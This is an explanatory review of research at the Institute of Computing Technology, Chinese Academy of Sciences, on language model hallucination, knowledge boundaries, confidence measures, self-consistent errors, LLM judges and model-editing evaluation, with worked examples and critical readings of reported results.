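# Research on language model hallucination and knowledge boundaries at the Institute of Computing Technology, Chinese Academy of Sciences

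## Who does this research, and how do they measure whether a model knows what it knows?

A large language model usually gives a fluent answer to a factual question whether or not its training data contained the information. Researchers call the answer a hallucination if it is false, or if documents supplied with the question do not support it. Several groups at the Institute of Computing Technology (ICT) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing study whether a model's behaviour can show that an answer is likely to be wrong before anyone checks it. A system could then withhold the answer, flag it for the user or look up a document.

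### The groups at ICT

Guo Jiafeng, Bi Keping and Ni Shiyu study knowledge boundaries together. Ni's list of *Publications* has eight papers on the subject, and Ni is the first author of five. Their 2024 papers list the CAS Key Lab of Network Data Science and Technology as their affiliation, and a 2025 paper lists the State Key Laboratory of AI Safety. Both laboratories belong to ICT.

Sun Fei and Tan Hexiang study wrong answers that a model repeats every time, and prompts containing texts that contradict each other. Pang Liang, who works with Ding Hanxing and Xu Shicheng, is an associate professor in ICT's Data Intelligence System Research Center, according to Pang's home page. Liu Shenghua and Bi Baolong study how efforts to make models more factual affect their use of supplied text.

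These groups overlap a good deal. Ni co-wrote a paper with Bi Baolong and Liu, and Ding Hanxing co-wrote one with Sun. Shen Huawei and Cheng Xueqi appear on papers across the groups. In the group's *Selected Publications*, they are listed last on Tan and Sun's 2025 paper on repeated errors, a position that by convention marks the senior researchers on a project. Cheng is also listed last on several of Ni's papers.

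### What it means for a model to know something

Parametric knowledge is what a model has stored during training in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The model's knowledge boundary separates the questions it can answer correctly using this knowledge from those it cannot. This boundary is blurred in practice because a model may answer one wording of a question correctly and fail on another. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), by researchers in Singapore, Hong Kong and Minnesota, therefore distinguishes two boundaries. A fact lies within the parametric boundary if at least one possible wording yields the right answer with a probability above some threshold. It lies within the outward boundary only if every wording tested does so. The ICT studies below mostly grade a model on a single wording of each question, so a wrong answer may mean that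 the model lacks the fact or that it would have answered another wording correctly.

Much of the practical interest comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system fetches documents and adds them to the prompt. Searching takes time and computing power, and a bad document can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A system that could locate the boundary of a model's knowledge would search only when the model didn't know the answer.

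### Three kinds of confidence

The most direct method is to ask the model how sure it is. Its answer, given in words or as a number, is called verbalized confidence. The ICT prompts typically ask for a short answer followed by "certain" or "uncertain".

Probabilistic confidence comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, compute it for an answer of n tokens as

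−(1/n) × Σ log P(token | question and earlier tokens)

A low value means high confidence. If a model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the value is about 0.16, and if it gives them 0.5 and 0.2, the value is about 1.15. A cutoff between those values would class the first answer as certain and the second as unsure. The researchers have to find the cutoff using a separate set of questions whose answers they have.

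Consistency-based confidence assumes that a model that has learned a fact should give the same answer each time. Ding, Ni and Bi (2025), in *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, first generated a reference answer with random variation switched off, then sampled ten more with it switched on. A small language model judged how many of the ten meant the same as the reference. This method works even when a company does not reveal token probabilities, but it requires eleven answers to assess one, and it also needs a cutoff.

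### Scoring the match between certainty and correctness

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?*, sort a model's answers into four cells. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions like this:

| | Certain | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 5 |
| Wrong | 35 | 20 |

Accuracy is 45%. The alignment score, which is unrelated to AI alignment in the broad sense, is the share of questions on which certainty matches correctness. Here it is 60%, because the model is certain and right on 40% of questions and unsure and wrong on 20%. Overconfidence, the share that the model answers wrongly while certain, is 35%. Conservativeness, the share that it answers correctly while unsure, is 5%. Alignment, overconfidence and conservativeness always add up to 100%.

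All of these measures are percentages of the whole set. An overconfidence of 35% therefore means that 35 of the 100 answers were marked "certain" but wrong. The chance that a "certain" answer is wrong is higher, at 35 out of 75, or 47%. The alignment score also rewards a model that is often wrong for doubting every answer, which affects several of the results below. If the model in the example marked all 100 answers "uncertain", it would still score 55%, but its user couldn't tell which answers to trust.

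When a model states its confidence as a number, researchers usually measure its calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 42 right (70%), a gap of 20 points. It gives another 40 at 60% confidence and gets 20 right (50%), a gap of 10 points. The ECE is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 points. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) uses ten groups, each covering an equal range of confidence. A low ECE does not mean that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 45% of the time and states 45% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero.

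### Overconfidence in the models of 2023

In the retrieval paper, Ni and colleagues measured five models that are now several generations old. They used Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with short factual answers, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, Natural Questions | Alignment, Natural Questions | Overconfidence, Natural Questions | Alignment, HotpotQA | Overconfidence, HotpotQA |
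|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-v1.5-7B | 26.3 | 28.9 | 71.0 | 19.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 29.9 | 43.5 | 54.9 | 52.1 | 45.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 40.0 | 52.1 | 44.4 | 42.3 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 38.5 | 56.5 | 37.9 | 68.8 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4 | 49.0 | 58.8 | 36.7 | 55.1 | 39.3 |

Nearly all of the mismatch is overconfidence. Conservativeness never reached 6% for any model on either set. Vicuna was the extreme case, marking fewer than 3% of its answers on Natural Questions as uncertain. (The paper's running text attaches a figure of 18.94% to GPT-4's misjudged answers. That is the share of answers GPT-4 marked uncertain; its overconfidence was 36.66%.)

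A model that always answered "uncertain" would have had a higher alignment score than the real model in nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset. The exception is GPT-4 on Natural Questions, where always answering "uncertain" would have scored 51%. Some of the measured overconfidence probably comes from the grading, since the researchers counted a response as right only if it contained the reference answer, and a correct answer in different words would count as a confident error. But the grading seems unlikely to explain gaps this large.

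GPT-3.5 Instruct answered more questions correctly than ChatGPT on both sets but had a lower alignment score on both. Ni and colleagues suggest that further training on dialogue may improve a model's sense of its limits while reducing its accuracy somewhat, though two models are weak evidence. In the same paper, they also use the "uncertain" label to trigger document search.

### Stated confidence against token probabilities

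Even if models overstate their certainty in words, their token probabilities might be more informative. In the companion paper, Ni and colleagues compared verbal and probabilistic confidence on Natural Questions, using Llama2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct and two versions of GPT-3.5. They chose the probability cutoff on a fifth of the questions and tested on the rest. Probabilistic confidence had the higher alignment score for all four models: 72.5% against 45.1% for Llama2, 71.9% against 62.6% for Mistral, 65.5% against 51.8% for GPT-3.5 Instruct and 67.4% against 52.5% for ChatGPT.

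Token probabilities carried usable information about whether answers were correct, but much less than the raw comparison suggests. For Llama2, the tuned cutoff classed 88% of answers as unsure. Overconfidence fell from 53% to 5%, and conservativeness rose from 2% to 22%. Because Llama2 was wrong on 70.4% of the questions, classing every answer as unsure would have scored 70.4%, only two points below the probabilistic result. The margin was also about two points for Mistral, but about six for GPT-3.5 Instruct and about ten for ChatGPT, so the probabilities were more informative in the stronger models. In all four models, verbalized confidence scored lower than classing every answer as unsure would have.

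The same comparison with a constant reply casts doubt on Ni and colleagues' conclusion that models perceive their limits better on unfamiliar ground. They asked the two GPT-3.5 models to name a celebrity's parent, and then to name a child of that parent, which is harder because training text more often mentions the fact from the celebrity's side. Alignment was higher on the harder questions, with probabilistic scores of 86% and 88% against 68% and 77% on the easier ones. But the models answered only about 15% and 13% of the harder questions correctly, so always replying "uncertain" would have scored about 85% and 87%. On the easier questions, the probabilistic scores were 14 and 19 points above those of the best constant reply, "certain". By this standard, the models distinguished right from wrong answers better on familiar material.

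The certainty a model stated in words was also only loosely related to the probabilities behind its answers. Across individual questions in Natural Questions, the rank correlation between the two, where 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.22 and 0.37. When the researchers sorted the questions into ten groups by probability and compared group averages, it rose to between 0.75 and 0.95. Stated certainty therefore tends to follow probability on average but is a poor guide to it for a single answer. The best cutoff for the probabilistic method differed markedly from one dataset to another, so someone applying it to a new kind of question needs fresh questions with known answers to set the cutoff.

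### Models that also process images

Ding and colleagues extended the comparison to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and added consistency as a measure. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DeepSeek-VL2-16B and LLaVA-v1.5-7B on 500 to 550 questions from each of three datasets: Visual7W for basic visual understanding, Dyn-VQA for questions that need outside knowledge and several steps, and MMMU Pro for expert-level problems. Verbalized confidence was the least reliable measure overall. Probabilistic confidence beat it in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Consistency beat it for LLaVA and DeepSeek, but not reliably for Qwen. On Dyn-VQA, simply asking Qwen for an answer and a certainty label scored 76%, while plain consistency scored 54%.

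Asking Qwen for its certainty in a second turn, after it had answered, raised its overconfidence from 14% to 67% on Dyn-VQA and from 33% to 43% on Visual7W, but hardly changed it on MMMU Pro. Ding and colleagues suggest that the answer already in the conversation acts as false evidence of the model's ability.

The comparison put verbalized confidence at a disadvantage, because the other two methods had a cutoff fitted to similar questions and it had none. In one variant, the researchers had the models state a probability between 0 and 1 and then fitted a cutoff to it. LLaVA's alignment score on MMMU Pro rose from 25% to 61%, close to the 67% for consistency and the 68% for token probabilities. DeepSeek gained on all three datasets, while Qwen gained only on MMMU Pro and lost 17 points on Dyn-VQA. Much of the weakness of verbalized confidence in LLaVA and DeepSeek therefore came from where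 the models set the boundary between "certain" and "uncertain".

When told that its answer looked wrong, LLaVA rejected every answer it had given. It scored 89.95% for alignment on Dyn-VQA this way, slightly above the 89.76% for the consistency method, which requires repeated sampling.

Ding and colleagues also compared each model with the text-only language model inside it, using Dyn-VQA questions that have both a picture version and a text-only version. With pictures, the models answered fewer questions correctly but were also less confident, and their alignment scores rose. The researchers interpret this as reduced overconfidence. That is fair, though lower accuracy makes a high score easier to get.

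### Where current models stand

None of the models above is close to the state of the art at the end of 2026. For recent commercial models, the most useful figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall by Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluation firm. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only in part. This rate is not interchangeable with overconfidence. If the model in the 100-question example declined the 25 questions it was unsure about, its hallucination rate would be 35 out of 60, or 58%, while its overconfidence would be 35%.

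In autumn 2026 the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate for OpenAI's models had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort and on an earlier version of the test. So some current models decline nearly all the questions they cannot answer, while others still guess on about half of them.

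A model that knows more is not necessarily better at recognizing what it doesn't know. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the list, 68%, but a net score of 46, where correct answers add and wrong ones subtract. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which fits the firm's description, Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, or roughly two thirds of those it failed to get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, without being among the top three for accuracy. In November GPT-6.2 Astra moved up to second place in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

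In August 2026, Şenol and colleagues at Tarsus University and Arizona State University tested 14 models on 3,000 questions beyond the knowledge boundary, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The questions concerned invented people and places, events after the model's training, very obscure facts, and documents from which the researchers had removed the answer. Their composite score weights declining or hedging at 30%, not stating falsehoods outright at 45%, and calibration (one minus the ECE) on the answers a model asserts at 25%. Scores ran from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet, and the four Claude models ranked highest.

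A model could hold back often and still be poorly calibrated. Claude 4.5 Haiku held back on 86% of the questions, but its expected calibration error (ECE) on the rest was 42 points. GPT-5.4-mini held back on only 28% and had an ECE of 37 points. Claude 5 Sonnet's ECE was 14 points. GPT-5.4-mini came twelfth even though it found the answer in all 259 documents that still contained it, so an inability to read plain text does not explain the low scores.

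The ranking needs some caution, partly because a rule-based program sorted the responses. Two people independently checked 560 of them and found that the program had understated restraint by about 14 percentage points on average. The error was about 12 points smaller for the Claude models than for the others, which exaggerates Claude's lead, although the same four models still came first under the human labels. The test also favours models that hold back in general, since most of its questions lie beyond the boundary by design. Şenol and colleagues could rule out blanket refusal for the documents, because the models nearly always gave the answer once it was restored, but they ran no matching set of answerable questions for the invented names, recent events or obscure facts.

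## Which wrong answers escape detection, and how reliable are tests of truthfulness?

A system can use confidence to catch wrong answers only if the model is less confident in them than in its right ones. Researchers at ICT have found several types of errors and questions for which this isn't true. They have also found that some common tests make models look more accurate than they are.

### Popular wrong answers

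*Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models favour famous names when they get a fact wrong. The researchers asked six models for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. The models were Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B, three sizes of Qwen2.5 and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). The researchers measured a model's confidence in an answer by the average probability of the answer's tokens.

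They couldn't inspect the training data, so they used Wikipedia to estimate how often a model had met each fact. They had three measures:

- The popularity of the question's entity, such as the film, is the number of Wikipedia pages in different languages linked to it.
- The popularity of the answer is the same count for the person or city that the model names.
- Co-occurrence is the number of Wikipedia documents that mention both.

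Ni and colleagues conclude that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the right ones. The evidence is strong for basketball, where the five models other than ChatGPT named a more popular city than the true birthplace in 69% to 79% of their errors. ChatGPT's median wrong city had 186 linked pages, compared with 75 for the median true birthplace. The evidence is weak for films and songs, where the share was only 44% to 64%, because random picks from the dataset's right answers would be more popular than the true answer about half the time. The directors ChatGPT wrongly named were mostly obscure, with a median of 5 linked pages, compared with 21 for the true directors. The models were also least accurate on basketball, at 4% to 35%, so they may give famous names mainly when they have learned very little about a subject.

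Confidence in a wrong answer also tended to rise with co-occurrence. With the other two measures held constant, the rank correlation was 0.50 for ChatGPT on films and 0.66 on songs, and between 0.14 and 0.46 for the other models. It was close to zero on basketball, where few documents mention both a player and a birthplace. The correlation was no weaker in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 than in the 7-billion-parameter version.

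Even so, correct answers usually appeared alongside the question's entity far more often than wrong ones. For Qwen2.5-32B, the median correct performer appeared with the song in 48 documents, and the median wrong performer in none. The researchers therefore trained a small neural network that uses the model's confidence and the three measures to estimate the chance that an answer is correct. On average, confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.356 to 0.050. The alignment score rose from 77.1% to 83.7%.

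Popularity had little to do with the fall in ECE. When the researchers gave the same network only the model's confidence, the ECE still fell to 0.052, while the alignment score stayed at 77.1%. The popularity measures mainly helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC measures this separation as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding co-occurrence raised the AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877.

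Most of that improvement came from Wikipedia rather than the model. On films and songs, co-occurrence alone had an alignment score of about 87%, compared with 81% to 82% for the model's own confidence. Counting the documents that mention both a film and its supposed director is close to looking up the answer. When the models had to estimate popularity themselves, the average alignment score rose only to 79.0%. A system with access to Wikipedia might do better to search for the answer directly.

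### Errors that a model repeats

Consistency-based confidence fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied these repeated mistakes, which they call self-consistent errors, together with researchers at the Chinese technology company Meituan. For each question, they recorded the answer r* that a model gives with random variation switched off. They then sampled fifteen more answers at a temperature of 0.5, a setting that allows moderate variation. The answer r* is a self-consistent error if it is wrong and

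r₁ ≡ r₂ ≡ … ≡ r₁₅ ≡ r*

where ≡ means that two answers have the same meaning. A language model checked this by testing whether each answer implied the other. A single differing sample makes the error inconsistent, so the number of self-consistent errors depends on the temperature. At a higher setting, some of them would probably vary.

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, using science questions from SciQ and general knowledge questions from TriviaQA. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

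The researchers then tested four types of detector on Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model:

- Token probability is the log-probability measure of confidence described earlier.
- P(True) is the probability that the model replies "true" when asked whether its answer is correct.
- Semantic entropy measures how widely ten sampled answers spread over different meanings.
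- A probe is a small classifier that predicts errors from the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing the text.

Each detector had to separate right answers from an equal number of either inconsistent or self-consistent errors. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the four models and two datasets. The last two rows show the researchers' own method, the cross-model probe.

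| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, same dataset as in training | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe, other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Cross-model probe, same dataset | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Cross-model probe, other dataset | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy went from being one of the best detectors to performing slightly below chance on self-consistent errors. This is almost true by definition, because the researchers selected errors that did not vary across repeated samples, while some right answers do vary. The other detectors' declines are more informative because none of those detectors relies on repeated sampling. Even a model's internal states distinguished its self-consistent errors less clearly from its right answers.

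The cross-model probe brings in a second model, called the verifier. Different models seldom repeat the same mistakes: of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama3.1-70B to make the same one consistently. The method has four steps:

1. The original model answers the question.
2. A probe reads the original model's internal states at the last token of the answer and gives an error score, s₁.
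3. The verifier processes the same question and answer without writing anything, and a separate probe gives a score, s₂, from the verifier's internal states.
4. The final score is (1 − λ)s₁ + λs₂. The researchers choose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, by trying values on a separate set of answers.

On self-consistent errors, adding the second model raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 when the probes were tested on the dataset they were trained on, and from 0.75 to 0.83 on the other dataset. The method needs one extra pass through the verifier per answer, whereas earlier methods that compare two models need 10 to 20 extra generated answers. But someone has to label answers as right or wrong to train the probes, and the method needs access to both models' internal states, which companies generally do not provide for their commercial models.

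Much of the benefit may come from using a stronger model. For Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on Llama3.1-70B alone reached 0.874, and combining the two added only about 0.005. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best weight on the verifier was 1, which ignores the original model. The developer of the strongest available model could not get this benefit, because there would be no stronger verifier to use. Small verifiers helped a little. Llama3.2-3B, which is smaller than the model it was checking, raised the AUROC to 0.845.

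### Right answers that look uncertain

Checking for consistency can also make a model seem unsure when its answers are all correct. If someone asks for a drug that relieves headaches, for example, a model may alternate between ibuprofen and acetaminophen (paracetamol), which are both right. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) introduces MACE, a set of 12,000 questions for measuring this effect. Each question has one, two, four or six right answers. A question might ask for one person who won a certain prize, and the researchers can increase the number of right answers by widening the range of years while keeping the wording the same.

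Llama-3.1-70B answered 48.0% of single-answer questions correctly and 61.7% of questions with six correct answers, but its consistency-based confidence fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. This fall was nearly three times as large as the 8-billion-parameter model's, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the larger model knowing more of the right answers. Token probabilities also fell, from 77.6% to 71.0%, because the model spreads its probability over several possible first words. P(True) changed less, from 79.3% to 75.5%, because checking one answer does not require choosing among several.

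Their remedy, Semantic Confidence Aggregation, samples twenty answers, groups those with the same meaning and adds up the probabilities that the model gave them:

confidence = Σ P(C), over groups C with P(C) > τ

where P(C) is the sum of the probabilities of all the sampled answers in group C, and τ is a cutoff for discarding unlikely groups. The cutoff made almost no difference. With τ set to zero, the grouping no longer matters either, and the score is simply the sum of the twenty probabilities.

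Suppose that a model gives two right answers a probability of 0.45 each. In twenty samples, each comes up nine times, and the other two samples are stray answers with a probability of 0.05 each. Consistency is 9 out of 20, or 0.45, and the aggregated score is 18 × 0.45 + 2 × 0.05 = 8.2. Now suppose that only one answer has a probability of 0.45 and comes up nine times, while the other eleven samples are all different, with a probability of 0.05 each. Consistency is still 0.45, but the aggregated score falls to 9 × 0.45 + 11 × 0.05 = 4.6. The method thus distinguishes a model that alternates between a few likely answers from one that guesses widely.

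The score does not measure whether the likely answers are right. A model that alternated between one right and one wrong answer would also score 8.2, and a self-consistent error would score higher. The score can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. Wang and colleagues say the method improves calibration, but they evaluate it by AUROC, which measures only how well it ranks answers.

The new method's measured gains are small. For Llama-3.1-70B on the full mixture of questions, it had an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.753 for plain consistency. Both scored higher on single-answer questions alone, at 0.805 and 0.802. The new method had the best results for most of the models tested, but P(True) did better for Qwen2.5-32B on the mixed questions. For Llama-3.1-70B on Natural Questions, the new method scored 0.756 and plain consistency 0.780.

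### Language models as judges

Measuring any of this requires deciding which answers are right, and researchers often use another language model as the judge. A judge given the correct answer can be quite reliable. When Tan and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B this way, a manual check found one disagreement in 300 cases. Judging is harder without a reference answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested whether seeing the reasoning that led to an answer helps such a judge.

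They classed GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as strong judges, based on their size and accuracy in answering factual questions. Seven smaller models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, were the weak judges. They gave each judge either the answer alone or the answer with its reasoning, and asked whether it was certain that the answer was correct. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the truth on 500 Natural Questions items, for answers from Qwen3-8B and from DeepSeek-V3.1.

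| Judge | Qwen3-8B, answer only | Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | DeepSeek, answer only | DeepSeek, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (weak) | 58.2 | 33.2 | 75.8 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-14B (weak) | 58.0 | 36.4 | 75.8 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (weak) | 38.6 | 28.4 | 77.8 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4o (strong) | 74.0 | 74.0 | 88.0 | 51.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (strong) | 63.4 | 76.2 | 80.4 | 49.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (strong) | 75.8 | 84.0 | 90.0 | 55.8 |
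| Rejecting every answer | 76.8 | 76.8 | 53.6 | 53.6 |

All seven weak judges accepted more answers and became less accurate when they were given the reasoning along with the answers. For example, only 23.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right, but as a judge, the same model accepted 57.8% of them when given the answers alone and 88.0% when also given the reasoning.

The strong judges did better with Qwen3-8B's reasoning. DeepSeek and Claude used it to reject wrong answers they had previously accepted. But on the multi-step questions of HotpotQA, the reasoning made all three strong judges less accurate, some slightly and some clearly, because they rejected more right answers. And when DeepSeek wrote the reasoning, every judge became far less accurate, including DeepSeek itself. GPT-4o accepted 91.6% of the answers, though only 46.4% were right. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning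 looks plausible even when it leads to a wrong answer.

A test set with mostly right answers can hide this leniency. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it was given the reasoning. But 94% of the answers were right, and it accepted 99% of them. On harder mathematics problems, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, adding the reasoning lowered its accuracy from 67.9% to 57.9%.

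To find out what the judges were responding to, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant sentences at the start of the reasoning, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. The answers stayed the same, but GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and Qwen3-8B's from 91.0% to 61.0%. Putting the same sentences at the end had a smaller effect. Making the inserted sentences false usually lowered acceptance further. The judges were clearly influenced by how well the reasoning read, as well as by whether its statements were true. They had to give a verdict immediately, so the results may not hold for judges that can reason first.

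### Tests of model editing

Model editing tries to correct a single fact by changing a model's weights or adding a small component, without retraining the whole model. Earlier studies reported success rates of about 96%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, written with researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using real questions that the model had previously answered wrongly. The average success rate was 38.5%.

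The researchers evaluated three models with both the older test and their own, more realistic one. On the new questions, the average success rate was 95.6% under the older test and 38.9% under the realistic one. The rate also fell on two established sets of editing questions, from 95.6% to 43.8% and from 96.5% to 55.7%, so the new questions were not the main reason for the difference.

One flaw in the older tests was teacher forcing, a technique borrowed from training. A language model normally writes one token at a time and continues from what it has already written. Under teacher forcing, the test program supplies the correct tokens so far and has the model predict only the next one. For example, an edit might be meant to teach a model that the photographer Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola, where each name is one token. In normal use, an edited model that begins with "Walter" would go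 on to give an entirely wrong name. The test program instead replaces "Walter" with "Horacio", which makes "Coppola" much easier to predict. If the model then predicts "Coppola", it gets credit for half the answer.

The older tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. In one example, the correct answer was "April 1st" and the edited model wrote that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd". The older tests would have checked only the first two words. They also gave partial credit for matching tokens and used the bare question from the edit, without the instructions that normally surround a question in practice.

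Yang and colleagues varied these conditions separately for five editing methods on Llama-3-8B. Their averages can be arranged so that each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Test condition | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Older test | 97.1 |
| Add instructions to the question | 80.5 |
| Let the model continue from its own tokens | 61.3 |
| Have a language model judge the whole answer | 54.5 |
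| Let the model decide when to stop | 34.4 |

In this order, removing teacher forcing and then letting the model decide when to stop each lowered the score by about 20 points. With the bare question, removing teacher forcing lowered it by only 4 points, while letting the model decide when to stop lowered it by about 61, so teacher forcing was only part of the problem. Two of the methods, GRACE and WISE, often produced the right answer but then failed to stop and added false information. In those cases the edit had stored the fact in some form, but the user would still have received a wrong answer.

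Even the 38.5% comes from making one edit at a time on a fresh copy of the model. When the researchers made 1,000 edits in a row, average success on the new questions fell to between 7% and 12%, depending on the model. The best method, a restricted form of fine-tuning, still reached 23% to 53%, but it also damaged most of the unrelated answers the researchers checked. GRACE left those answers intact but corrected only about 2% of the errors.

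## Can a model's confidence and truthfulness be improved?

Editing individual facts works poorly, so researchers at ICT have put more effort into correcting a model's confidence. If the confidence is accurate, a system can at least use it to decide which answers to trust. One group has also tried to make the answers more truthful by changing a model's internal states as it generates text.

### Probes before and after the answer

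A probe can estimate whether a model will answer correctly before the model has written anything. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully Exploiting LLM Internal States to Enhance Knowledge Boundary Perception*, compared such early estimates with estimates made from the finished answer. For the early estimates, they took the internal state of a middle layer at the last token of the question. For the later ones, they used the same layer's state at the last token of the answer, or its average over all the answer's tokens. The probe was a small neural network, which they trained on 1,000 questions the model had answered correctly and 1,000 it had answered wrongly. The method needs labelled answers and access to internal states, but very little extra computation.

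The table gives alignment scores in percent for Natural Questions and for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The "after" columns use the average over the answer's tokens. The "constant" columns show the score from labeling every answer "certain" or every answer "uncertain", whichever is higher.

| Model | Natural Questions, before | Natural Questions, after | Natural Questions, constant | MMLU, before | MMLU, after | MMLU, constant |
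|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 73.7 | 74.8 | 73.9 | 62.9 | 68.7 | 57.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 73.8 | 75.4 | 72.5 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 72.7 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 69.3 | 72.6 | 68.7 |
| Llama2-13B | 68.7 | 71.2 | 67.7 | 64.9 | 69.2 | 50.6 |

Ni and colleagues conclude that models are good at perceiving their knowledge boundaries before answering and somewhat better afterwards. The evidence is weak on Natural Questions, where estimates made before answering scored at most 1.3 points above a baseline that gives every question the same label. For Qwen2-7B, the probe used before answering labelled every question "uncertain". With 10,000 training questions, the lead over this baseline grew to 3 to 6 points for estimates made after answering, but only to 0 to 3 points for those made before. On MMLU, the probes were clearly informative for three of the four models.

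Comparison with the constant label also affects how to interpret another result. When the models wrote out brief reasoning before answering Natural Questions, their alignment scores fell, and the researchers suggest that reasoning may weaken a model's ability to recognize its limits. But the models also answered more questions correctly, which greatly lowered the constant label's score. For Llama3-8B, the probe's score on finished answers fell from 75% to 68%, while the constant label's fell from 72% to 56%, so the probe's lead grew from 3 points to 12.

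### Asking the question in another form

The same paper introduces Consistency-based Confidence Calibration (C3), which checks whether a model's confidence survives a change in the form of the question:

1. The model answers the original question, and a probe labels the answer "certain" or "uncertain".
2. The model lists ten possible answers.
3. The researchers remove duplicates and make four multiple-choice questions from the first two, four, six and eight candidates.
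4. The model answers these questions, and a probe labels its confidence each time.
5. If the original label was "certain" but all four new labels are "uncertain", the original label becomes "uncertain". C3 never changes a label in the other direction.

C3 raised the share of wrong answers labelled "uncertain" by 5.6 percentage points on Natural Questions and 4.9 on HotpotQA, averaged over the four models and the two ways of reading the state after an answer. For Llama2-7B on Natural Questions, for example, the share rose from 85.3% to 91.2% when the probe used the last token.

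Labelling every answer "uncertain" would raise this share to 100%, so it also matters how many right answers C3 relabels as uncertain. With the last-token probe on Natural Questions, 51% to 67% of the answers C3 relabelled were wrong, depending on the model, and the rest were right. Among the answers still labelled "certain", 37% to 49% were wrong, compared with 42% to 53% before C3. The alignment score rose by 0.3 to 2.2 points across the two datasets. C3 requires the model to write a list of candidates and four more answers.

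### Training a model to state its confidence

*When to Trust LLMs* (Tao, Yao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project by ICT and the Chinese technology company Alibaba, used reinforcement learning to try to improve the confidence that a model states in its answer. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights so that its answers earn higher scores from a reward function.

Their first version used a single reward that favoured good answers with high confidence and poor answers with low confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell, but so did accuracy, probably because a model could get the reward for a poor answer by stating low confidence.

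The final version, CONQORD, uses two rewards. The first, Q, comes from a separate model that learned to rate answers from pairs in which people had preferred one response to the other. The second compares answer i with every other answer j:

R(i) = Σ (cᵢ − cⱼ) × (Qᵢ − Qⱼ)

where c is the stated confidence. Suppose that two answers have quality scores of 2 and 1. If the model states confidences of 0.9 and 0.4, the comparison contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it states them the other way round, the comparison contributes −0.5. The total reward is Q + 0.4 × R.

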